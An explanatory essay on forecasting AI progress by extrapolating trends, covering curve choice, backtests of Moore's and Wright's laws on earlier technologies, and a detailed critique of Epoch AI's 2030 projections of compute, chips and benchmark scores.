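# Forecasting AI capability and deployment by extrapolating current trends

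## How a trend projection is built and what makes it reversible

To extrapolate a trend, an analyst measures how fast a quantity has been changing, works out what has been driving the change, and extends the rate into the future, assuming the drivers continue. Demographers and epidemiologists have long used this method. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use it too, because several quantities in AI have grown at fairly steady rates for years, including the computing power developers use to train their systems and the length of the tasks those systems can finish. Much of the data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending, chips and test scores, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on long tasks.

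A driver is any factor the analyst thinks is causing the trend, such as investment, computing power or regulation. A projection is a statement of what follows if the named drivers continue. A prediction is a bolder claim about what will happen, all things considered.

Climate science distinguishes predictions from projections more carefully than most fields. CPUC's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, from California's utilities regulator, defines a climate prediction as an estimate of how the climate will actually evolve from a given starting state, and a climate projection as the simulated response to a scenario of assumed future emissions. IPCC (2014), a glossary from the UN's climate panel, describes baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy beyond what governments have already adopted or planned, as "not intended to be predictions of the future". New policies therefore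 wouldn't show that such a scenario was wrong. AI forecasters make the distinction less carefully. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* works out what would follow "on current trends", which is a projection, and then adds that the most likely outcome is for those trends to mostly continue, which is a prediction.

### Choosing an indicator and collecting the data

A trend projection starts with an indicator, something the analyst can count. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, is convenient because it has a natural unit and no upper limit. Capability is harder to measure. Researchers usually score AI systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and a percentage score can't exceed 100. Eventually the benchmark saturates, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in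 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, with human experts at roughly 90%.

METR measures AI capability with a time horizon instead of a percentage score. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system finishes with a given probability, usually 50%. It has no upper limit in principle, but in practice METR runs out of hard tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the set. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable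 with that set of tasks.

The analyst next collects the dated values, choosing which models to include and how to handle missing measurements. A reader of the finished chart never sees these choices. Epoch AI keeps only scores that were plausibly the best when published, which is sensible but means the record can never go down. METR's enlarged task set has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

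### Exponentials and sigmoids

With the data in hand, the analyst picks a curve. The default in AI is the exponential, which arises whenever growth is proportional to the current level:

y(t) = y₀ · e^(gt)

Here y₀ is the starting value, t is time and g is the growth rate. The doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles, is T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g. It stays the same however large y gets. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

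ln y = ln y₀ + g·t

which is the equation of a straight line with slope g. That is why forecasters draw these charts on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies by a constant. Exponential growth shows up as a straight line, and extending it takes a ruler.

Small differences in slope compound into large differences in the projection. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in one year and 35 in three, while one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8 in one year and 512 in three. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts a seven-month doubling time to growth of over 200% a year and projects AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The arithmetic is correct, but the factor applies to whatever indicator was used in the fit, and usefulness need not grow in proportion to that indicator.

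Exponential growth is also fragile. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers growth of the form dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is the level of technology. Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1. If r is lower, growth is slower, and if r is higher, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists call the r = 1 case a "knife-edge".

The main rival is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling L:

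y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

The inflection point t₀ is the moment of fastest growth, when y has reached half of L. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that dropping the 1 next to it hardly changes y. This leaves L·e^(g(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential, so the early part of a sigmoid is, for practical purposes, exponential growth.

Some invented numbers make the point. Each column below starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

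| Year | Exponential | Sigmoid, ceiling 10,000 | Sigmoid, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

Up to year 5, the columns differ by at most about 3%, so an analyst whose measurements are off by 10% cannot choose between them. By year 15, the largest forecast is 34 times the smallest.

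Epidemiologists know how hard it is to estimate a growth curve's ceiling from early data. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, found that its estimate of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point, after a forecast would have been most useful. Epoch AI avoids the worst of this problem when it fits sigmoids to benchmark scores, because it can set the ceiling in advance at a perfect score, but nobody knows the ceiling for time horizons, if there is one.

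METR fits an exponential to its time horizons rather than a sigmoid, arguing that growth has shown no sign of slowing and that small differences in early data produce very different ceilings. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's data for 15 leading models released up to November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Their curve is closer to the data than METR's, but they minimised the error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithms. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on a few recent models with long horizons. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison with METR's curve isn't fair.

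The paper's sigmoid also failed quickly. METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed inflection. A sigmoid's inflection comes at half its ceiling, so the ceiling couldn't have been much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the low end of METR's interval for it is 5 hours.

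Ge and colleagues' better suggestion is that AI capability is a product of several technologies, each with its own sigmoid. The first was larger language models, and the next was training those models to reason step by step. They prove that such a product grows exponentially before the earliest inflection point, keeps growing at a declining rate while the later technologies take over, and flattens after the last inflection point. On this account, a long straight line on a logarithmic chart comes from a succession of technologies, and whether it continues depends on whether someone develops the next one. Their fitted version tracked METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened afterwards. So far the flattening has not appeared in the capabilities METR can measure best. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,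 Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still on an exponential path, with models weaker on work that calls for judgment.

Curves other than sigmoids can also fit the same data as an exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four shapes to METR's more recent results and found that they matched about equally well. By September 2028, the exponential reaches tasks that take a human one month. An accelerating curve reaches them in November 2027, and a saturating one almost never does.

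### Drivers, ranges and breaks

If the data can't determine which curve to extrapolate, forecasters have to choose by looking at what drives the trend. Epoch AI describes its procedure as looking at how a quantity has grown, investigating the causes, and assuming that growth continues unless there is an obvious reason why it shouldn't. The causes matter most here, since exponential growth in training compute, for example, is believable only as long as someone can pay for the chips.

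The analyst then extends the curve and puts a prediction interval around it, which is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. The interval widens further into the future because forecast errors grow. It also assumes that the curve is the right one, so an interval around an exponential leaves out the possibility that the exponential ends. Epoch AI draws 90% intervals around its benchmark forecasts and tells readers that the true uncertainty is larger.

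It also leaves out trend breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend's growth rate, either up or down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) relays an example from METR in November 2026. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI systems doing AI research. Two years earlier, AI systems doing AI research had hardly affected the trend.

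### Two meanings of "reversible"

A projection is reversible if the trend it extends may slow, stop or turn back when the trend's drivers change. This doesn't mean that people can undo the trend's social effects after they have happened. If AI translation put a city's translation agencies out of business and AI progress then stalled for good, the trend would have stopped, but the translators would have retrained or retired and the agencies wouldn't come back. A social effect can also be undone while the trend continues. If a school dropped an AI tutor after one bad term, the effect on its pupils' lessons would be gone by the autumn, while the capability trend would continue as before.

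Spending, electricity use and employment can all fall when a trend reverses, but the best benchmark score on record can only level off. A trend can also change its own drivers, as happens in epidemics. *The cross-scale correlations between individuals and nations in COVID-19 mortality* describes deaths that grew almost exponentially at first and then levelled off as societies added medical resources and controlled the spread.

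Something could stop any trend, so calling a projection reversible is useful only if the forecaster states which driver matters, how much it would have to change, and by when the change would show in the indicator. A hypothetical projection might read, "Training compute will grow fourfold a year while spending on AI chips at least doubles; if spending grows by less than half in any year, compute growth will drop below threefold within the following two years." The forecaster has to include the delay because a loss of investor confidence might take years to affect the compute figures. Epoch AI judged that developers' existing spending plans already matched the trend up to 2028.

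No observation can count against the projection "if current trends continue, compute will grow fourfold a year", because the condition restates the outcome. If compute grows more slowly, the forecaster can say that current trends didn't continue. Naming a driver, such as spending, avoids this problem because the driver can be checked separately from compute. If spending holds up but compute growth collapses, the projection was wrong. If spending collapses but compute growth is unaffected, the forecaster picked the wrong driver.

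Published forecasts usually fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI's summary lists the most credible reasons for a departure from trend: investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and substantial automation of AI research. These are real drivers, but the list has no thresholds or dates. Sarma and colleagues are more specific about thresholds, proposing that planners drop the assumptions behind slower scenarios once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own or have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

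### From chips to society

People mostly want to know how AI will affect jobs, medicine or security, and a projection connects training compute to those effects in stages. Inputs (money, chips, electrical power) produce capability, companies deploy that capability in products and workplaces, and deployment affects society. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and societal transformation, and they point out that a technologist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They mention inputs as a possible extra stage, and say that inputs are easier to observe but that a given amount of compute doesn't determine what a system can do.

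Inputs predict capability only loosely, even in Epoch AI's own figures. Training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation across models in scores on GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. Differences in data, methods and many other factors account for the rest.

AI's performance on benchmarks can differ from its performance in deployment because benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, while real work depends on colleagues, context and goals that change partway through. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the length of real tks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Data from two companies over a few months is thin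 evidence about a growth rate, and Anthropic hadn't released comparable data. But it is decent evidence that benchmark results and performance on real work are different quantities.

Forecasters have the worst record at timing the step from deployment to social effects. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also warn against relying on that precedent, because software spreads much faster than wiring. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. Governments and firms also respond during this step, sometimes to the forecast itself.

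Errors compound along the chain. If each of the three links is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the end of the chain is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3. If the errors all go in the same direction, the factor is eight. This is quite likely, because deployment also affects compute. Investors pay for the next round of chips because deployment brings in revenue, so disappointing results in the workplace would eventually lower the compute figures too.

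## What tests on earlier technologies show about extrapolation

Researchers can test extrapolation on technologies whose history is already known, even though forecasts for 2030 can't be checked yet. In a backtest, they fit a formula to the data up to a past date and compare its forecasts with what followed. There are two main backtests of technological trends. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculated how large the errors of one simple method should be and checked this on 53 technologies. Both papers mostly forecast the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of something, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. They drew on largely the same database, so the second test isn't an independent check on the first.

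### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for a more general claim, that a technology's unit cost p falls exponentially with time:

p(t) = p₀ · e^(−rt)

Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s, proposed that cost depends on cumulative production x, the total number of units ever made:

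p = B · x^(−w)

Here B and w are constants, and each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage. If w is 0.32, the cut is 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Moore's law extends a trend in dates, while Wright's law extends a driver. They give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. If x = x₀ · e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

p = B · x₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

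which is Moore's law with r = wg. Nagy and colleagues found that this relation held closely across their technologies.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production stops growing at its old rate. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20% and that doublings have been taking three years. Under either law, cost falls by about 7% a year. If demand then weakens and doublings start to take six years, Moore's law predicts that twelve years later cost will be 41% of what it was when the slowdown began, while Wright's law predicts 64%.

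Solar power will probably go through a milder version of this. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. Extending the trend in cost over time gives a median solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law, with plausible deployment figures, gives $12 to $15.

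Past data make it hard to tell whether costs follow Wright's law, which ties them to cumulative production, or Moore's law, which ties them to time. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) backtested both laws on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have, and it still beat Moore's law only slightly. The margin was small because cumulative production is a sum, so booms and slumps largely average out. By their approximation, if production grows by about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production has only a twentieth of the variance of production's own growth rate. Cumulative production is then close to a straight line over time on a logarithmic scale, which makes its effect on cost hard to distinguish statistically from that of time.

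Causation is also a problem, because cheaper products sell better, so falling costs raise production as well as the other way round. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) avoided both problems by studying American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended on the needs of the war rather than on price, and output rose steeply and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for instance, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed per vehicle kept falling. Using 152 monthly series on labour productivity and cost data for more than 500 products, they attributed about half of the decline in cost to production experience and half to the passage of time.

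On that split, halving the growth of cumulative production would slow the fall in cost by about a quarter. Wright's law alone would imply a slowdown of half, and Moore's law alone would imply none. The split varied a lot between products, though, so it is a poor guide to any single one.

### Six formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues used annual data series spanning 10 to 39 years and covering chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a mixed group that included beer. They tested Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula based on annual production, and two combinations. They fitted each formula to all the data before a given year, forecast the later years, and repeated this for other years.

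Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law was close behind, though the gap was somewhat larger over longer periods. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the final comparison. Its extra parameter had matched noise in the past data, which is a common form of overfitting.

Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Errors were large even at short range, and the square root of the logarithmic error then grew by about 2.5% a year. Farmer and Lafond's version of this measure is easier to use.

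### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) − r + n(t)

Each year y falls by the drift r, and a random shock n, with standard deviation K, pushes it up or down. In this random walk the shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value and continues at the average past rate. An analyst who fits a straight line instead expects cost to return to the line after a bad year.

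Now suppose the forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and wants to look T years ahead. There are two sources of error. Future shocks add up, contributing K²·T to the variance. The forecaster also doesn't know the true drift, only an average of m noisy changes. That average has variance K²/m, and because the forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by T, it contributes K²·T²/m. Together:

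error variance = K² · (T + T²/m)

The table gives the value of the bracket.

| Years ahead (T) | 5 yearly changes | 10 yearly changes | 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 60 | 33.3 |

Six years of data contain five yearly changes, so for a five-year forecast the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10. Half of that is the second term, which comes from not knowing the drift. The two terms are equal whenever a forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back.

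The cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year, with K around 0.15, so the central forecast for five years ahead is about 61% of today's cost. With six years of data, which give five yearly changes, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.15 × √10, or about 0.47 on the logarithmic scale. The forecaster would also have to estimate K from those five changes, so the 95% prediction interval runs from 16% to 226% of today's cost, which is too wide to settle whether modules will get cheaper. With 33 yearly changes, the interval narrows to between 29% and 126%.

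Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making every forecast the data allowed from six consecutive annual values, up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. The errors grew with distance much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, probably because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Adding a parameter for this gave a good match, but Farmer and Lafond had chosen its value to fit the errors, and direct estimates from the individual series averaged much lower.

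Forecasts based on longer records had smaller errors, at least up to 16 yearly changes, so old data were still informative. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. DNA sequencing, for example, had both the fastest improvement and the largest shocks.

Newer tests are fairly encouraging. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that forecasts of renewable energy costs made with this method have typically stayed within their 95% intervals. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts for energy technologies against costs in 2019. Statistical models were more accurate than panels of experts, but both underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because policy and market forces had changed the energy sector.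 *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test in which a model borrowed from the study of competing species forecast processor transistor counts for 2014 to 2018 better than Moore's law, a simple exponential, did.

### When a steady trend slows

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, rose from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz over about 40 years, according to the computer scientist John Hennessy (2019). The growth depended on Dennard scaling, the tendency of smaller transistors to use less power, which let engineers raise speeds without overheating the chip. The rapid growth stopped when Dennard scaling ended. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) identifies power consumption as the limit on further gains from a single processor, and slides on the report date the stall to 2004.

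Clock speed grew by about 20% a year on average over Hennessy's 40 years, including the years when it was flat. An analyst in 2004 who extended that average rate to 2019 would have forecast a 15-fold increase, but the actual increase was far smaller. The random walk formula would have given little warning. A long, smooth record produces a small K and a large m, so the prediction interval is narrowest just before a steady trend breaks. Chip temperatures were better evidence of the coming slowdown than past clock speeds.

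Computing as a whole kept improving because manufacturers put several processors on each chip. This fits the idea that technologies succeed one another, each following its own sigmoid. Observers could defensibly say that progress in computing had slowed or that it had continued, depending on the indicator they used.

Farmer and Lafond's data contain several trend breaks, which add to the forecast errors they measured. The breaks weren't common or large enough to make the forecasts useless overall. But that result is an average over 53 technologies, and the error for any single technology can be larger.

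Sometimes a slowdown is visible in the parts of a trend before it is visible in the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into the turbine, which has become about 4% cheaper a year, and installation and other project costs, which haven't fallen at all. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, and Baumgärtner and Farmer project that the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. AI could follow the same pattern if models keep getting cheaper but the cost of having people check their work doesn't fall.

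### Missing failures

None of these researchers had a random sample of technologies. Nagy and colleagues included technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, so a new kind of battery that firms abandoned after four years would be left out. Lafond and colleagues, who took their series from published studies of learning curves, concede that their sample is probably strongly biased.

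Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. This is reasonable for studying technologies that improve steadily. But they used each technology's full record to decide which to remove, and a forecaster partway through that record wouldn't have known whether the technology would be among them. The backtests are therefore good evidence about technologies that kept improving, but much weaker evidence that a promising new trend will last.

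AI forecasters face the same problem with indicators. People chart training compute and task length partly because both have grown steadily, and an indicator that stalled early would attract little attention.

### How far the results carry over to AI

AI has no unit of measurement that stays the same from year to year, as a kilowatt-hour does, because researchers replace benchmarks as models saturate them. The older data also have this problem, since a television from 1950 and one from 1970 are different products, but it is much worse for AI.

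AI's closest equivalent to a unit cost is the price of reaching a fixed score on a fixed benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but 3.23-fold on another. Both rates are faster than any in Farmer and Lafond's data, where even DNA sequencing got cheaper by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Applying their results to AI is itself an extrapolation, but if the link between speed and unpredictability holds at these rates, AI forecasts need wider intervals than forecasts for the older technologies did.

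AI records are also short, since METR's series on task length starts with models from 2019. Testing more models from the same years would help average out measurement error, which is a serious problem in AI, but it wouldn't show whether progress in those years was unusually fast. In a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values, so its precision depends on how many years the record covers, not on how many points it contains.

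METR's straight line against release dates has the form of Moore's law, while a forecast that ties capability to training compute is closer to Wright's law. As long as compute grows exponentially, the two forecasts will agree, and past data will be little help in choosing between them. They will diverge if investment slows, the case a reversible projection has to cover.

After choosing the driver, the analyst still has to decide whose activity counts. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that projections differed materially depending on how learning spread between regions and designs, even at the same learning rate. An AI forecaster must similarly choose between one developer's compute and the whole industry's. If developers learn quickly from one another, a spending cut at one company would barely affect the trend, but if they keep their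 methods secret, the cut could set that company back for years.

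## Epoch AI's projection of AI in 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, extends current trends in AI to the end of the decade. Google DeepMind, which commissioned the report, builds AI systems and gains if investors believe that bigger ones will pay off. The authors say the conclusions are their own, and they give enough numbers for readers to check most of them.

Epoch AI's projection depends mainly on compute. If developers keep using more, past trends show how much money, hardware and electricity they will need, and benchmark scores give a rough idea of what the resulting models will be able to do. This focus on compute is open to question because better algorithms and better data also improve models. Epoch argues that the most important algorithms, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), mattered because they let developers put more compute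 to good use. Developers can also use compute to generate training data. Epoch accepts that it could be wrong about algorithms, in which case AI might improve faster than projected.

### A thousandfold rise in training compute

According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending. *AI in 2030* extrapolates growth of 4 to 5 times a year and concludes that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. Fourfold annual growth would multiply compute by 4⁵ = 1,024 in five years. Fivefold annual growth would reach 1,000 times in about 4.3 years.

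Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the same work, puts this level of training compute at about 10²⁹ operations, which would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 over 3,000 years of continuous running. That matches the thousandfold increase only if a leading model of 2025 used about 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about five times that. Reaching 10²⁹ from Grok 4 would take only a 200-fold increase, which growth of 4.5-fold a year would achieve in early 2029. The thousandfold figure therefore fits a typical leading model of 2025 better than it fits Grok 4.

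The table lists the main growth rates alongside newer ones. The newer figures for training compute, training cost and computing power per dollar come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard dated 5 November. The 3.3-fold growth in installed chips comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales, and the 2.6-fold figure comes from a November headline in Epoch AI's *Publications*. The company figures are from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

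| Quantity | Growth per year, 2025 projection | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the largest models | 4–5× | 5× since 2020 |
| Installed AI chips, by computing power | 2.3× | 3.3× since 2022; 2.6× in the latest year |
| Cost of training a leading model | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3× | 1.5× since 2023 |
| Electrical power for the largest training runs | 2.1× | 3× for all of OpenAI's data centres, 2023 to 2025 |
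| Leading developers' revenue | 2–3× | 10× at Anthropic in 2025 |

Training compute is the money spent times the computing each dollar buys, so if costs grow 2.5-fold and computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold, compute should grow about 3.3-fold, well below the 4- to 5-fold figure. The newer rates fit much better, since 3.5 times 1.5 is about 5.2. They cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the 2025 figures for cost and chip performance were too low.

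The electricity figures aren't quite consistent either. According to *AI in 2030*, the largest training runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts, and growth of 2.1-fold a year would take them to about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Five years at that rate would multiply power by about 41, taking 100 megawatts to about 4 gigawatts. Reaching 10 gigawatts would require starting from about 250 megawatts.

### How long training can outgrow the supply of chips

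The largest discrepancy in the table is between training compute and installed chips. In a footnote, the authors explain that a leading training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it operates, so training has room to grow faster than the total. They don't say when the room runs out, but their own rates imply an answer. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and runs don't get longer, the share after t years is

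share = 2.5% × (g / 2.3)^t

Taking 2.5% as the share in mid-2025 gives the following.

| Growth in training compute | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 10% | 30% | 52% |
| 4.5× | 13% | 51% | 100% |
| 5× | 17% | 82% | 179% |

In the middle row, one training run uses half of the world's AI chips by the start of 2030 and all of them by the end of that year.

The real limit is lower, because developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and that in 2024 experiments used more of its research compute than final training runs did. OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. To use half of the world's AI chips for one training run, OpenAI would first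 have to gain control of most of them.

Longer training runs hid this problem in the past. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to them. If that means a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, the computing power in use at any moment grew only about 2.7-fold a year, not much faster than the installed stock. But leading runs seem to have settled at around two months. A developer who trains for much longer risks being overtaken by a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. If runs have stopped getting longer, all of the growth has to come from chips.

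Newer data leave it unclear how soon the limit will be reached. If training compute grows fivefold a year and installed chips grow 3.3-fold, the share will be 16% at the start of 2030. If installed chips instead grow 2.6-fold a year, as they did in the latest year, it will be 47%.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 by comparing companies instead of training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic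 growth dramatically. So the two growth rates will probably converge within a few years, either because training compute grows more slowly or because chip production accelerates.

### Investors, bottlenecks and automated research

Epoch AI names several possible causes of a departure from trend. Shortages of chips or energy would slow AI down, automated research would speed it up, and investor sentiment and regulation could do either.

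Investors have not pulled back so far. In the retreat Epoch AI describes, progress stalls, and companies give up on expensive training runs and sell existing abilities cheaply. Instead, capital spending by the biggest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, an increase that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as on track with an earlier projection. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, it was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

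The supply of AI chips has tightened, and by May 2026 the hourly price of using one had risen by about 30% that year. Epoch AI now thinks a shortage of computing power is likely near if current trends continue, especially for AI agents, which have to process long inputs. *AI in 2030* also projected that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text, possibly before 2027, and move on to images, video and text written by AI.

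The best evidence that automated research has begun to matter is METR's November 2026 estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Epoch AI treated automated research as a key reason AI could advance faster than it projected, and left it out of its central forecast.

Epoch AI also considered whether developers might put their compute into finding efficient methods or serving users instead of ever larger training runs, but thought this unlikely to slow the trend. A shift of this kind may have happened anyway. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in July 2026, a year after its release. Fivefold growth over that year would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have been spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods, and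 that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

AI developers had enough hardware for larger training runs. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a unit of measurement. Running for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, it could complete about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as training Grok 4 took. Someone may have done a run of that size without announcing it. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models after early 2025, so its figure of fivefold growth since 2020 is weak evidence about the past year and a half.

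### Fitting curves to benchmark scores

To project capability, the authors take the record scores on each benchmark and rescale them so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Then they fit a sigmoid with its ceiling at 1, which leaves only the growth rate g and the inflection point t₀ to estimate. For a rescaled score s, the sigmoid's formula rearranges to

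ln( s / (1 − s) ) = g·(t − t₀)

so the logarithm of the odds of success follows a straight line, which the forecaster can extend just like an exponential on a logarithmic chart. Suppose the best rescaled score rises from 30% to 70% in one year. The log-odds go from −0.85 to 0.85, and at the same pace the score reaches 90% about ten months later and 95% five months after that.

By this method, AI would solve SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in 2026. It would solve RE-Bench, whose research engineering tasks take people about eight hours, in 2027. It would solve FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions with checkable answers, perhaps as early as 2027. Open-ended questions about biology laboratory protocols would take until 2030, though that date is very uncertain.

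The 90% prediction intervals account for the scatter of past scores around the curve and the uncertainty in g and t₀. Epoch AI calculated them assuming that the sigmoid and its ceiling are correct. But a benchmark with mistakes in its answer key may have a real ceiling below 100%, and nobody knows the highest possible score on RE-Bench, so Epoch AI had to choose a ceiling for it. The intervals also don't account for trend breaks or the possibility that developers have tuned their models to a test. Epoch AI could fit curves only to benchmarks on which AI had already made progress.

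A less obvious limitation is that the benchmark curves are fitted against time rather than compute, even though Epoch AI argues that compute drives progress. In the terms of older studies of technology, the forecast has the form of Moore's law, although the argument behind it has the form of Wright's law. The curves would not change if compute growth slowed, so a reader who doubts the compute projection can't use them to estimate how much capability would be lost.

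Since publication, AI has tended to improve faster than older trends implied. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose by 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In April 2026, a study listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Trend lines that rely on data from before reasoning models will therefore tend to predict advances later than they occur.

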